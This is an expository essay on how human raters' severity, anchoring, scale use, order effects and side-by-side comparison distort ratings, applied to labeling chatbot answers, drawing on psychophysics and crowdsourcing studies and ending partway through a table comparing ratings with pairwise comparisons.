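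A second dispute concerns an experiment with unpleasant noise. Ariely and his colleagues played people a 30-second scream, then asked one group whether they would hear it again for 10 cents and another whether they would for 50 cents. People then named the lowest payment they would accept for hearing it for various lengths of time. They asked for 40 cents on average after the low anchor and 60 cents after the high one. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn’t Make a Summer*, reran the experiment with 116 students in Bologna, who asked for 20 and 25 cents, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a post on the blog Data Colada, objected that the new results were too imprecise to count as a failed replication. Nearly half of the students' prices were 10 cents or less, so a low anchor could not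 have lowered them much, and the data were compatible with an effect even larger than the original.

Sample size is less of a problem in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations* (Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof, 2020), which had 316 participants. They rolled a ten-sided die twice to set a price between €0 and €9.90, said whether they would sell a bottle of wine for that price, and then named their lowest selling price. People with high rolls asked for €6.07 on average and people with low rolls asked for €5.79, which is not a reliable difference.

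Despite these failures, anchoring can occur even when people can see that a number is random. Yoon and his colleagues tested 392 students and found that both social security digits and random numbers clearly affected buying prices, in a classroom and in a laboratory. The effect also persisted when each product had its own anchor, the case in which anchoring can change the order in which one person ranks the products.

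Two reviews estimate the average size of the anchoring effect. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, combined 53 studies of prices and found an average correlation of 0.27 between the anchor and the price, with 0.21 for openly random anchors and 0.42 for anchors with some relevance to the product. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, which covers 2,601 results across anchoring research, reports an average difference of 0.83 standard deviations between answers given after high and low anchors, but weaker or absent effects when the anchor is a random number or when people have incentives.

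Labelers who rate chatbot answers may well see a sample answer with a score attached, or a score that another labeler or a program has already suggested. Those scores look informative, so going by the reviews, they should shift ratings more than a random number from a wheel of fortune would.

### Differences between raters

Raters also differ when they see the same items under the same instructions. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026), eight language models summarized the emotion of sentences in one to five emojis. Three fluent Bangla speakers each rated all eight models' summaries of 290 Bangla sentences on a scale from 1 to 5, which gave 6,960 ratings.

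The three annotators' average ratings were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31, while the best and worst models were only 0.34 points apart. Differences between annotators accounted for 22.1 percent of the total variation in the ratings, and differences between models for 0.7 percent.

Because every annotator rated everything, their severity affected all eight models equally. Many labeling projects instead divide the work among annotators, and a model's score can then rise or fall by more than a point depending on who rates it. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, a study of how experts judge Chinese paintings, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) note more generally that averaged ratings mix the quality of the items with how raters use the scale.

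Sadab and Sakhawat first described their annotators' agreement as low but positive, because the correlations between pairs of annotators were 0.17 to 0.18. But correlation ignores consistent differences in how harshly annotators score and how widely they spread their scores. Krippendorff's alpha counts those differences as disagreement, and it was 0.014, barely above chance. For one pair with a correlation of 0.166, alpha was −0.109, slightly worse than chance.

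### What standardizing removes

The usual remedy is to standardize each rater's scores:

z = (score − the rater's average score) / the rater's standard deviation

Subtracting each labeler's average removes constant severity, and dividing by the labeler's standard deviation removes a constant difference in spread. In Section 1, one labeler gave a pair of answers 6 and 5, and the other gave them 4 and 3. After this adjustment, their scores would be identical.

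In the emoji study, standardizing each rater's scores would raise agreement only from about 0.01 to about 0.17, which is still very low. We can estimate this from the average correlation between raters, because the correlation formula already subtracts each rater's average and divides by each rater's standard deviation. When every rater has the same average and spread, the version of alpha that uses squared differences almost equals the average correlation.

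The annotators mostly disagreed about the summaries themselves. Each extra emoji raised one annotator's rating by 0.33 points and another's by 0.09, but made no clear difference to the third's. Sadab and Sakhawat found correlations of −0.36, 0.07 and 0.00 between the annotators' rankings of the eight models. Comparisons would have removed the differences in severity, but annotators with such different tastes would probably still have picked different winners. The researchers calculated that a reliable ranking of the models would take 27 annotators, and that no number of sentences could make up for having only three.

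Standardizing also can't restore distinctions that a rater never recorded. An annotator who averages 4.35 on a five-point scale must have given at least 35 percent of the summaries a 5, and adjusting the scores afterwards can't separate those summaries.

Standardizing each rater's scores can do harm when raters saw items of different average quality. If one rater scores only a strong chatbot and another scores only a weak one, both chatbots end up with an average of zero, which erases the difference between them.

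The same thing happens with the two sets of answers in the range-frequency example. The answer of quality 60 got 4.75 in the first set and 3.25 in the second. The first set's average rating was 3.63 and the second's was 4.38, with a standard deviation of 2.09 in both. If different labelers rate the two sets, standardizing turns the answer's scores into +0.54 and −0.54. This widens the gap from 1.5 points to the equivalent of 2.25, because the second set really was better and standardizing removes its higher average as if it came from leniency.

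Standardizing also fails to remove errors that change during a session. Suppose a tired labeler's average score drifts from 5 in the morning to 3 in the afternoon, although the answers are equally good. Standardizing subtracts the overall average of 4 from every score, so the morning's answers keep their two-point advantage, now expressed in standard deviations. Standardizing the morning and afternoon separately would fix this, but only if the two batches were equally good. The pull of the previous item, described in Section 2, changes from one answer to the next, so no single correction per rater can remove it. Showing each rater the items in a different random order makes such errors average out across raters, though each person's own scores still contain them.

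Anchoring poses a similar problem. An analyst may know that a group of raters leaned toward a suggested score, but has no dependable way to work out how far each rater leaned and subtract the effect. In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues examined more than 50,000 anchored estimates and concluded that measurements of how strongly each person responds to anchors are not reliable enough.

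## Can people say how much better one thing is than another?

A comparison shows which of two answers is better but not by how much. We could also ask people for the size of the difference, but Section 2 gave one reason to doubt their answers. Students who had to say how many steps separated two lines were usually wrong, even when the lines were identical. That test was demanding, though, because only the exact number counted as correct. The numbers could still be useful if people reliably gave bigger differences bigger numbers, and more useful still if "twice as good" always meant the same thing.

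### Magnitude estimation

The American psychologist S. S. Stevens believed that people could report the strength of a sensation directly. In the 1950s he developed magnitude estimation, in which participants give each stimulus a number in proportion to how strong it seems. They may use any positive number. Often the experimenter first presents a reference stimulus and gives it a number, such as 100. A light that seems twice as bright as the reference should get 200, and one that seems half as bright, 50. Schütze and Sprouse (2011) explain in *Judgment Data* that Stevens wanted to avoid a weakness of rating scales, on which the step from 1 to 2 may not equal the step from 4 to 5.

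Stevens concluded that for brightness, loudness, heaviness, length and similar qualities, equal ratios between stimuli produce equal ratios between sensations. If going from 10 to 20 units of light makes a lamp look 1.26 times as bright, so does going from 50 to 100. This implies a power law:

sensation = k · intensity^n

The constant k depends on the units, and the exponent n depends on the sense. Multiplying the intensity by c multiplies the sensation by c^n, whatever the starting intensity.

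Marks (1974), in *On scales of sensation*, gives average exponents ranging from one-third for brightness to more than 3 for electric shocks to the fingers. With an exponent of one-third, doubling the light makes it look only 2^(1/3), or 1.26, times as bright, and it takes eight times the light to double the brightness. With an exponent of 3, doubling the current makes a shock feel 2³, or 8, times as strong. Appalachian State University's *Representative Exponents* lists many values in between, including these:

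| What people judged | Exponent | Effect of doubling the stimulus |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a patch of light in the dark | 0.33 | 1.26 times |
| Area of a square | 0.7 | 1.62 times |
| Length of a line | 1.0 | 2.00 times |
| Sweetness of sugar | 1.3 | 2.46 times |
| Force of a squeeze | 1.7 | 3.25 times |

If these numbers are true ratios, magnitude estimation recovers everything a comparison loses. A labeler could say that one chatbot answer is three times as good as another, and a developer could use that figure directly.

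### How stable the exponents are

The exponent for a given sense should be roughly constant if it describes how sensation grows. Marks compiled dozens of exponents for loudness, and those from magnitude estimation and related methods ranged from 0.37 to 0.85, with a median of 0.54. Other experiments asked people to judge differences between sounds, for example by setting one sound halfway between two others, and their median exponent was half as large, at 0.27. A tenfold rise in sound pressure makes a sound 3.5 times as loud under the higher median, but only 1.9 times as loud under the lower one.

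The exponent varies partly because of the range of stimuli, and a narrower range usually produces a larger exponent. This resembles the range effect in Section 3. In an extreme case, a participant might use the numbers from 10 to 100 in every session. The exponent would then be 0.5 if the loudest sound had 100 times the pressure of the quietest, and 1 if it had only 10 times the pressure. The procedure also affects the exponent, which is larger when the experimenter names the numbers and participants adjust the sound to match than in ordinary magnitude estimation.

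Averages also hide differences between individuals. Marks notes that exponents can vary by a factor of at least two among people in the same experiment. Suppose one listener has an exponent of 0.4 and another has 0.8. When sound pressure rises tenfold, the first reports that the sound is 2.5 times as loud, and the second 6.3 times. Their average exponent, 0.6, gives a fourfold increase in loudness, which neither listener reported.

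The instructions can also shift the numbers people give. *Comparison of Two Theories of "Ratio" and "Difference" Judgments* (Birnbaum, 1980) describes experiments in which Clairice Veit asked people for the ratio of darkness between gray papers, with 100 meaning "equal". The largest average answer was 531 when the examples in the instructions ran from 25 to 400, and 735 for the same papers when the examples ran from 12.5 to 800. The examples appear to have worked much like the anchors in Section 3. According to Birnbaum, researchers on both sides of the dispute over ratios accept that the number given to the reference stimulus also affects how people use numbers.

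Some changes of context leave the exponent unchanged. In *Magnitude estimation of short electrocutaneous pulses*, Babkoff compared two experiments on electric pulses that used the same number and range of stimuli but differed in context. The constant k changed between them, but the exponent did not. A change in k alone doesn't affect the ratios between estimates, because it multiplies every estimate by the same factor.

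Supporters of magnitude estimation also pointed to experiments in which people match one sense to another without using numbers, for example by drawing a line as long as a light is bright. The exponents from magnitude estimation predict these matches. With exponents of 0.33 for brightness and 1.0 for length, the line should grow as the light's intensity to the power 0.33. But the psychologist Fred Attneave noted in 1962 that the predictions would be the same if people's use of numbers distorted every exponent by the same factor. If the true exponents were half as large, 0.165 and 0.5, the predicted power would still be 0.33. Matching therefore supports the ratio between the exponents, but it doesn't show that a light people call twice as bright as another looks twice as bright to them.

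### Ratios or differences

In 1961 the psychologist Warren Torgerson suggested that a person perceives "but a single quantitative relation" between two stimuli, rather than a separate ratio and difference (quoted in Elmasian and Birnbaum, 1984). On this view, people told to judge ratios and people told to judge differences make the same comparison but report it differently.

People who follow the instructions literally should order some pairs differently when judging ratios than when judging differences. Suppose four items have perceived strengths of 1, 3, 4 and 7. The ratio of 4 to 1 is larger than the ratio of 7 to 3, but the difference between 4 and 1 is smaller than the difference between 7 and 3. An experiment has to vary both items in the pair to detect this, because ratios and differences always give the same order when every item is compared with the same reference.

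Birnbaum reanalyzed nine experiments that met this condition. People had judged the heaviness of weights, the loudness and pitch of tones, the darkness of gray papers and dot patterns, how likable adjectives made a person sound, and how far east or west American cities lay. In all nine, the "ratio" and "difference" judgments put the pairs in nearly the same order. Rose and Birnbaum (1975), in *Judgments of differences and ratios of numerals*, found nearly identical answers to the two questions even when the items were printed numbers. In *Malleability of "Ratio" Judgments of Occupational Prestige*, people also seemed to order pairs of occupations the same way under both instructions, although prestige is a social quality with no physical scale.

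But if people judge only one relation, is it a ratio or a difference? Torgerson thought that the choice would be "a decision not a discovery", because the order of the pairs fits either. Birnbaum argued for differences. In his account, a participant senses how far apart two items are and then picks a number from the kind of series that the instructions suggest, such as 100, 200, 400 and 800. Each equal step in perceived difference then doubles the answer. If s(A) and s(B) are the perceived strengths, the reported "ratio" is

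R = e^(s(A) − s(B)) = e^(s(A)) / e^(s(B))

The right-hand side is a ratio, so the answers fit a ratio formula even though the participant only subtracted. For example, people readily said how many times as "easterly" Philadelphia was as San Francisco, and their answers fitted a ratio formula well. But the question has no true answer, because a map has no point of zero easterliness.

The main rival theory, which Stanley Rule and Dwight Curtis developed from Attneave's work, held that people judge ratios but exaggerate them when putting them into numbers. By their average estimate, a reported "seven times" corresponds to a perceived ratio of only 3.76. Birnbaum found that this theory fitted all nine experiments less well than the subtraction theory. It could come close only by assuming that people exaggerate far more than Rule and Curtis had measured.

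People can judge some ratios. *Tests of the abilities to judge ratios* (2019) reports that people judged ratios of length accurately but ratios of heaviness and brightness inaccurately, and that most could not judge ratios of brightness at all. This may be because a line has an obvious zero, and a person can imagine laying a short line along a longer one. Torgerson's idea that people perceive only one relation between stimuli also fails as a general account of perception. In *Ratios and differences in perceptual comparison*, people learned to respond to one relation without using numbers, but both ratios and differences influenced their responses. Perhaps people register both relations but use only one when they have to assign numbers to brightness or prestige.

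Another test is whether number words work as multipliers. Weskott and Fanselow's *On the Informativity of Different Measures of Linguistic Acceptability* describes an experiment by Ellermeier and Faulhammer in which listeners adjusted a tone until it was twice as loud as another, then adjusted a further tone until it was three times as loud as that. Tripling first and doubling second gave the same result, but this result did not match the tone they produced when told to make one six times as loud as the original. "Twice" and "three times" therefore each had a fairly consistent effect, but the effects were not multiplication by 2 and by 3. Fixed steps up a subjective scale would produce the same pattern, since two steps add up to the same total in either order.

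### Judgments without a common scale

The British psychologist Donald Laming questioned whether people have an internal scale to read from. In his view, people judge each stimulus relative to others they have just encountered. According to Stewart and colleagues, his 1984 model was the only earlier theory of naming that, like theirs, did not rely on stored magnitudes. If Laming is right, a person who has just called a sound 50 and now hears a slightly louder one mostly adjusts the 50. A 1980 study of magnitude estimation, cited in Stewart and Chater's *No Unified Scales for Perceptual Magnitudes*, found evidence for this. When successive sounds were similar in loudness, the previous estimate explained two-thirds of the variation in the next one. Stevens randomized the order of his stimuli and averaged over many trials, so his curves don't show this dependence.

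Stewart and Chater tested whether people judge different kinds of sound on a single scale of loudness. On each trial, 32 students heard a tone in one ear and a hiss in the other and said which was louder. The critical trials always used the same medium tone and medium hiss. On the trial before, students had heard either the quietest tone with the loudest hiss or the loudest tone with the quietest hiss. They were more likely to call the medium hiss louder than the medium tone after the quiet tone and loud hiss than after the loud tone and quiet hiss. This means they judged each sound as closer in loudness to the previous sound of its own kind. If they had put all the sounds on one scale, the previous tone should have affected their judgment of the hiss as much as their judgment of the tone.

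The title of Stewart and Chater's paper is broader than this result. The effect largely disappeared when the tone and the hiss swapped ears between trials, so it may arise early in hearing rather than in judgment. The researchers also accept that it may not extend to other qualities. Still, if a tone and a hiss don't share a scale of loudness, a poem and a piece of food safety advice may not share a scale of quality.

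### Magnitude estimation of sentences

Linguists have tested the method on a task closer to judging chatbot answers. They often ask native speakers how acceptable a sentence sounds, and in 1996 Bard, Robertson and Sorace proposed using magnitude estimation for this. The idea is that people can estimate acceptability in the same way as brightness or loudness (Keller, 2003, *A Psychophysical Law for Linguistic Judgments*). A participant sees a reference sentence with a value such as 100 and gives 200 to a sentence that sounds twice as acceptable. Supporters hoped the method would capture finer distinctions than a seven-point scale allows.

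The linguist Jon Sprouse argued in *Magnitude Estimation and the (non-)Linearity of Acceptability Judgments* that acceptability has no zero point equivalent to silence for loudness, so each participant has to invent one. The distances people report are therefore stable, at most, for one person and one reference sentence. When he compared two versions of an experiment that used different reference sentences, the values from the first did not predict those from the second. Participants also tended to rate ungrammatical sentences below the reference even when the reference was less acceptable. In a later study, which Schütze and Sprouse summarize, he found that participants could not make ratio comparisons of acceptability at all. People also made little use of the freedom to choose any number, and kept returning to a few round ones, such as multiples of ten.

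Weskott and Fanselow tested whether magnitude estimation carries more information than simpler scales. In German, the object of some clauses can come before the subject, which is grammatical but sounds less natural. Students judged such sentences by magnitude estimation, on a seven-point scale, or as "acceptable" or "unacceptable". For each method, the researchers calculated how much of the variation in judgments word order explained, since a larger share means less noise.

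| Experiment | Yes or no | Seven-point scale | Magnitude estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, averages for each sentence | 95% (two groups) | 96% | 98% |
| 2, averages for each sentence | 83% and 91% | 92% | 96% |
| 3, averages for each person | not used | 79% | 54% |

Magnitude estimation did slightly better in the first two experiments, but Weskott and Fanselow regarded the methods as equivalent. Those results come from only eight sentences per experiment and are averaged over many students, which smooths out differences in how each person uses numbers. The third experiment shows that such averaging can hide a difference between the methods. The averages for each sentence were again almost equally informative under both methods, but magnitude estimation did much worse in the averages for each of the 24 students. Weskott and Fanselow suspect that the freedom to choose any number added differences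 between people that had nothing to do with the sentences.

A larger study, *Quantifying sentence acceptability measures* (Langsford, Perfors and colleagues, 2018), supports this explanation. It used 150 pairs of English sentences. In each pair, linguists had published one sentence as acceptable but not the other. Separate groups of 135 people rated the sentences on a five-point scale or by magnitude estimation. The five-point ratings showed no reliable difference in 24 pairs, and the magnitude estimates showed none in 44. Standardizing each person's estimates, as described in Section 3, reduced the 44 to 35. Everyone who did magnitude estimation had first practiced on lines until their answers were close to the true ratios, so misunderstanding of the task is unlikely to explain the worse result.

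### What the numbers still carry

The same study also shows that people were fairly consistent in their own magnitude estimates. When they judged the sentences again after a short unrelated task, their average estimates closely matched the first set, though some people may have remembered their first answers. The match was clearly weaker when a new group made the second set of judgments. Standardizing the estimates narrowed this gap, so much of the disagreement between groups came from differences in how individuals used numbers.

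Langsford and colleagues also checked whether the spacing between ratings reflects the sentences or just the format of the scale. They asked people to choose the more acceptable of two randomly paired sentences, then used a version of Thurstone's model to turn the choices into scores. These scores had a correlation of about 0.95 with another group's five-point ratings, although the choices involved no numerical scale. But because the sentences ranged from natural to plainly ungrammatical, the correlation supports only a rough spacing. One gap could be twice as large as another in one set of scores but not in the other, and the two sets could still correlate at 0.95.

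Judgments of differences can also be very orderly. In Veit's experiment with gray papers, Birnbaum reproduced the average difference ratings for all 49 pairings by giving each of the seven papers a single value, which left less than 1 percent of the systematic variation unexplained. He also concluded that people can judge ratios when the items are themselves differences, for example when they compare the distance from San Francisco to Denver with the distance from San Francisco to Philadelphia. Unlike easterliness, a distance has a true zero. A difference in quality does too, since two equally good answers differ by nothing.

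Asking a labeler whether answer A beats B by more than C beats D is therefore more reasonable than asking how many times as good as B answer A is. Some modern methods, examined in a later section, similarly ask for the strength of a preference. A labeler who calls one answer "much better" and another "slightly better" in the same session is probably reporting a real difference in the size of the gaps. But the size of the gap that "much better" describes can vary between labelers, and it can be larger in a batch of very uneven answers than in a batch of similar ones.

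## Which errors does a direct comparison remove, and which does it add?

If a labeler gives answer A a 5 and answer B a 4, the one-point gap reflects more than the difference in quality. We can write a rating as

rating = a + b·q + c + e

The answer's latent quality, q, is measured relative to the average answer. The severity a is a constant for each labeler, and is lower for harsher ones. The spread b is the number of points the labeler gives per unit of quality. The momentary context c covers temporary influences on the labeler's ratings, such as tiredness or a run of poor answers. The noise e covers everything else, including misreadings and the labeler's taste for that answer.

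### What cancels

When one person judges A and B together, the difference between the two impressions is

b·(q(A) − q(B)) + (c(A) − c(B)) + (e(A) − e(B))

When one person compares two answers, severity cancels because it is the same for both, and context cancels to the extent that it affects both equally. Spread remains, but it doesn't change which answer is ahead because b is positive. The noise also remains in full. If a different person judges each answer, nothing cancels.

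The size of the gain depends on how closely the errors in the two judgments move together. If each judgment has an error variance of σ² and the two errors have a correlation of ρ, then

variance of the difference = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

This is Thurstone's formula from Section 1 with equal spreads. Suppose that A is truly half a point better than B on a seven-point scale, and that the standard deviations are 0.8 for severity, 0.6 for context and 0.5 for noise. The error variance of one rating is then 0.64 + 0.36 + 0.25 = 1.25.

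| Who judges the two answers | Correlation of errors | Variance of the difference | Chance that A comes out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two different labelers | 0 | 2.50 | 62% |
| One labeler, on different days | 0.51 | 1.22 | 67% |
| One labeler, side by side | 0.80 | 0.50 | 76% |

To reduce the variance from 2.50 to 0.50 by averaging, a company would need five labelers to rate A and another five to rate B.

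A direct comparison removes only the errors that affect both answers equally. A labeler who prefers long answers will favor the longer one whether rating the answers separately or comparing them. The comparison also removes any quality the two answers share, so it can't show whether both are good or both are bad.

These errors cancel because one person judges both answers at the same time, so subtracting that person's side-by-side ratings would cancel them too. To find out whether comparing has an advantage of its own, an experiment has to test direct comparisons against differences between one person's ratings.

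### Comparing without scoring

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ran this test on seven tasks, each with 100 workers from the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. They randomly assigned each worker to give numbers or make comparisons. In five tasks, workers who gave numbers estimated how much of a box each of 25 circles filled, the ages of ten people in photographs, sixteen distances between American cities, the number of misspelled words in each of eight paragraphs, or the frequencies of ten piano notes. In the other two tasks, they rated ten advertising taglines or the relevance of twenty image search results. The workers who made comparisons saw the same items in pairs and chose the one they thought had the higher value.

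The researchers then turned the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers from the same worker was higher. They counted a tie as half an error. Taglines and search results have no correct score, so for those tasks "error" means the share of answers on which workers disagreed.

A revised version of the study, by Shah and colleagues, gives noticeably different error rates for some tasks. The table shows both sets, with median completion times from the revised version.

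| Task | Error in 2014: compared / rated | Revised error: compared / rated | Seconds: compared / rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle areas | 6% / 18% | 6% / 17% | 98 / 181 |
| Ages | 13% / 17% | 13% / 17% | 31 / 70 |
| City distances | 17% / 46% | 17% / 20% | 84 / 144 |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% / 46% | 40% / 42% | 316 / 525 |
| Piano notes | 20% / 31% | 20% / 29% | 66 / 134 |
| Taglines | 29% / 31% | 44% / 42% | 251 / 342 |
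| Search results | 22% / 27% | 31% / 35% | 105 / 185 |

In the 2014 figures, comparisons did better than ratings on every task, with a 29-point lead on city distances. In the revised figures, that lead shrinks to 3 points, and ratings do slightly better on taglines. Comparisons keep a large lead only on circles and piano notes, the two purely perceptual tasks. With about 50 workers in each format, the gaps of two to four points on the other tasks could be due to chance.

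Workers who compared items also finished every task sooner than workers who rated them. But if each item appeared in only one pair, as the 2014 description suggests, they gave half as many answers, so each comparison took about as long as a rating or somewhat longer.

Direct comparisons of circles contained about a third as many errors as comparisons derived from ratings, even though two ratings can be turned into a comparison and a comparison can't be turned back into ratings. If people compared two circles by estimating each area and picking the larger estimate, both methods would produce the same errors. Shah and colleagues concluded from the results for circles and piano notes that people do not compare by scoring each item and then subtracting.

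People might still form private scores that are finer than the numbers they report, which would make a weaker version of that idea true. Someone who senses that one circle fills 31 percent of its box and another 33 percent may write 30 for both, a tie that counts as half an error, but could still pick the larger circle when asked directly. The experiment therefore shows only that people don't compare circles using the numbers they would report. That is enough in practice, because a company that collects ratings gets only the reported numbers.

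Severity can't explain the gap, because each worker's severity canceled out when the researchers compared that worker's answers with each other. The gap must come from other sources, such as rounding, changes in context between answers, and the difficulty of turning an impression into a number. Ratings from different people would have done worse, because their differences in severity would not have canceled out.

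### When one bit is enough

A comparison can contain less error than a rating and still be less useful, because it carries at most one bit. Shah and colleagues tried to establish when the lower error makes up for this. They imagined a budget of n judgments for d items, spent either on rating every item equally often or on comparing every pair equally often. Ratings have normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of σ(r), and comparisons follow Thurstone's model with a standard deviation of σ(c). The researchers measured the average squared error in the estimated qualities, using the best possible method of estimation in the worst case. For ratings, this error is

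d·σ(r)² / n

For comparisons, they proved that it lies between

0.0008·κ·d·σ(c)² / n and (5/κ²)·d·σ(c)² / n

where κ = Φ(2B/σ(c)) · (1 − Φ(2B/σ(c))), and B is the furthest that any item's quality lies from the average.

In both formats, the error is proportional to the number of items, d, divided by the number of judgments, n. When n is large enough for the theorem to apply, which format has the smaller error therefore depends only on the two noise levels and the range of quality, not on d or n. Shah and colleagues advise measuring the noise in both formats on a few items with known answers before choosing one.

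However, the theorem only loosely bounds the threshold. Since κ is at most 1/4, comparisons are guaranteed to do better only when ratings are at least nine times as noisy, and ratings are guaranteed to do better only when they have less than about a seventieth of the noise of comparisons. Nearly every real case falls between these limits, and the researchers left the exact boundary for future work.

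A standard calculation shows when comparisons are more accurate than ratings for a large set of items close in quality. Recording only who won, and not by how much, keeps 2/π, or 64 percent, of the information in the noisy difference. But each comparison involves two items, so comparisons produce the smaller error when σ(c) is less than 1.13 times σ(r). If people scored each item and subtracted, with independent errors, σ(c) would be √2, or 1.41, times σ(r), and ratings would be more accurate. If the two errors have correlation ρ, comparisons are more accurate when ρ is above 0.36. When items differ widely in quality, σ(c) must be lower relative to σ(r) for comparisons to be more accurate, because the result of an obvious comparison carries little information.

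In the published version of the study, Shah and his co-authors infer from the error rates that σ(c) is generally less than 1.41 times σ(r). This shows that comparing two items directly is less noisy than subtracting their ratings, but not that it produces better estimates. If σ(c) were 1.3 times σ(r), for example, direct comparisons would have fewer errors than subtracted ratings, but ratings would still produce better estimates.

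The team also tested the estimates directly on three tasks. They repeatedly drew five workers at random from each format, fitted a model to their answers, put the results on the same scale as the true values, and compared the two. The last two columns below show the share of pairs in the right order, converted from Kendall's tau, the team's measure of agreement in order.

| Task | Squared error, comparisons | Squared error, ratings | Right order, comparisons | Right order, ratings |
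|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 0.358 | 0.350 | 64% | 56% |
| City distances | 0.168 | 0.330 | 77% | 54% |
| Piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 76% | 65% |

Comparisons gave a better order than ratings on all three tasks. On spelling, where the two formats had similar error rates, ratings had slightly lower squared error, but the difference is much smaller than the variation between draws of workers. This pattern would be expected if comparisons are better for ordering items and ratings contain some extra information about the distances between them.

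The result for city distances is hard to trust. In the revised figures, one worker's ratings put 80 percent of pairs in the right order, but five workers' combined ratings put only 54 percent in the right order. A few very inaccurate mileages may have distorted the averages. The combined results are also unchanged from the 2014 version, which reported a 46 percent error rate for rated distances, and they fit that older figure much better.

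### Order, near-ties and cycles

A comparison needs two items, and one of them has to come first. Suppose a labeler tends to favor whichever answer comes first, by an amount h. In Thurstone's model,

P(first answer wins) = Φ( (q(first) − q(second) + h) / s )

If h is half of s, the first of two equally good answers wins 69 percent of the time. Developers can randomize the order so that the bias doesn't favor any particular answer, but it still adds noise. An answer that is better by half of s would win 69 percent of the time without the bias. With the bias, it wins 84 percent of the time when it comes first and 50 percent when it comes second, an average of 67 percent.

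Language models that act as judges can be very sensitive to the order in which they see the answers. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo compare pairs of chatbot answers in both orders. Its preferred answer changed with the order in 47.1 percent of pairs, while choosing at random would have given 50 percent. All the answers came from one small chatbot, so many pairs were probably close in quality. People may be less affected, but this result is a reason to check their judgments for order effects too.

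People have trouble with close pairs too. Human labelers in the same study called 30.9 percent of pairs equal, even though they were told to use that option sparingly. Without that option, they would have had to guess or choose based on a trivial difference. If they then agreed on 80 percent of the clear pairs and half of the pairs they would have called equal, their overall agreement would be only 71 percent.

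When many labelers compare each pair, their guesses even out, and a Bradley-Terry model correctly treats a 50-50 split as equal quality. With only one labeler per pair, the data don't distinguish a guess from a confident preference. Allowing ties helps, but it brings back differences in how labelers use a scale, because one may call a small difference a tie while another picks a winner.

Comparisons can also contradict one another. Suppose a labeler picks the more accurate of two answers, but picks the clearer one when their accuracy differs by less than five points.

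| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 1 |
| B | 86 | 2 |
| C | 82 | 3 |

B beats A and C beats B on clarity, but A beats C because it is eight points more accurate. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. The psychologist Amos Tversky analyzed such preferences in 1969, using a model in which people compare two options one attribute at a time and then add up the differences. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, suggests that people generally do this when they see options side by side, but judge a single option by adding up its merits.

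Comparisons can form a cycle, in which a person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. One person's ratings can't, because numbers always have an order, but this doesn't mean ratings reflect what the person wants more accurately. A cycle doesn't prove that someone's tastes are inconsistent, because a labeler who guesses when comparing three equally good answers will produce one a quarter of the time. A company that collects only one pair of answers per prompt never sees cycles, so it can't tell how often they would occur.

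### What stands out side by side

Judging two items together also changes which of their features matter. Psychologists call this joint evaluation, as opposed to separate evaluation, where people judge one item alone. In one of Hsee's experiments, 112 students imagined hiring a programmer to use a computer language called KY. Some saw two candidates and others saw only one of them, and all named the salary they would pay. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reports the averages.

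| Candidate | KY programs written | Grade average (out of 5) | Salary, judged together | Salary, judged alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 70 | 3.0 | $33,200 | $26,800 |
| High grades | 10 | 4.9 | $31,200 | $32,700 |

Participants valued the experienced candidate at $2,000 more than the other in joint evaluation and $5,900 less in separate evaluation. The $2,000 difference could be due to chance, but the shift between the two conditions is much too large for that. Everyone answered in dollars, so the shift came from seeing the candidates together, not from the type of answer.

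Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to evaluate without something to compare them with. Students knew what a grade average of 4.9 meant, but few could say whether ten KY programs was a lot. On a scale from 1 (no idea) to 4 (a clear idea), they rated their understanding of the grades at 3.7 and of the programming experience at 2.1. Seeing 70 programs next to 10 showed them that 10 was comparatively few.

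If this explanation is right, giving people the missing information should remove the reversal. Hsee tested this with two CD players, one with less sound distortion and the other with room for more CDs. Students who knew nothing about distortion figures valued the clearer player more in joint evaluation and the one that held more CDs more in separate evaluation. When Hsee told other students the best and worst distortion figures on the market, they valued the clearer player more in both conditions.

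Joint evaluation is sometimes clearly better. Hsee (1998) found that people who judged one dinnerware set at a time valued a set of 24 intact pieces more highly than a set with the same 24 pieces plus seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets valued the larger one more. The larger set contained everything in the smaller one, so the separate judgments are hard to defend.

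In other cases, it is less clear which judgment is better. Bazerman, Loewenstein and White asked people to imagine settling a dispute with a neighbor. When people saw both settlements together, 75 percent found $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbor more acceptable than $500 each. When they rated the settlements one at a time, 71 percent rated the equal split higher. A comparison makes the extra $100 easier to notice, but the unfairness is obvious even without one. We can't determine from either format how much fairness should count.

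The same mechanism can exaggerate small differences. Hsee and colleagues give the example of two business school applicants who scored 610 and 590 on an admission test. If nothing else differs, people comparing them side by side will always favor the 610, however little 20 points may mean. When people compare chatbot answers, a slightly longer answer or a tidier list could gain weight in the same way. Length didn't have this effect in Bansal and colleagues' study, where preferred and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words.

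The other options on offer may also affect people's choices more than the prices they name. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences* proposes that people who name a price think of outside standards, such as what similar goods cost, and so give less attention to the options in front of them. If so, an absolute judgment is more stable when the judge has a good outside standard, which labelers scoring a chatbot answer from 1 to 7 usually lack.

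### Do ratings and comparisons agree?

Bansal and colleagues tested how often ratings and direct comparisons lead to the same preference between two chatbot answers. Thirteen people rated 1,000 answers from 1 to 7, and another thirteen compared the same answers in 500 pairs, with ties allowed. Four people judged each item, and the researchers combined the judgments of three. They report that the two formats gave different results in 58 percent of cases, though the figure in their detailed breakdown is 59.4 percent.

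| Result of ratings | Comparison: tie | Comparison: A better | Comparison: B better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
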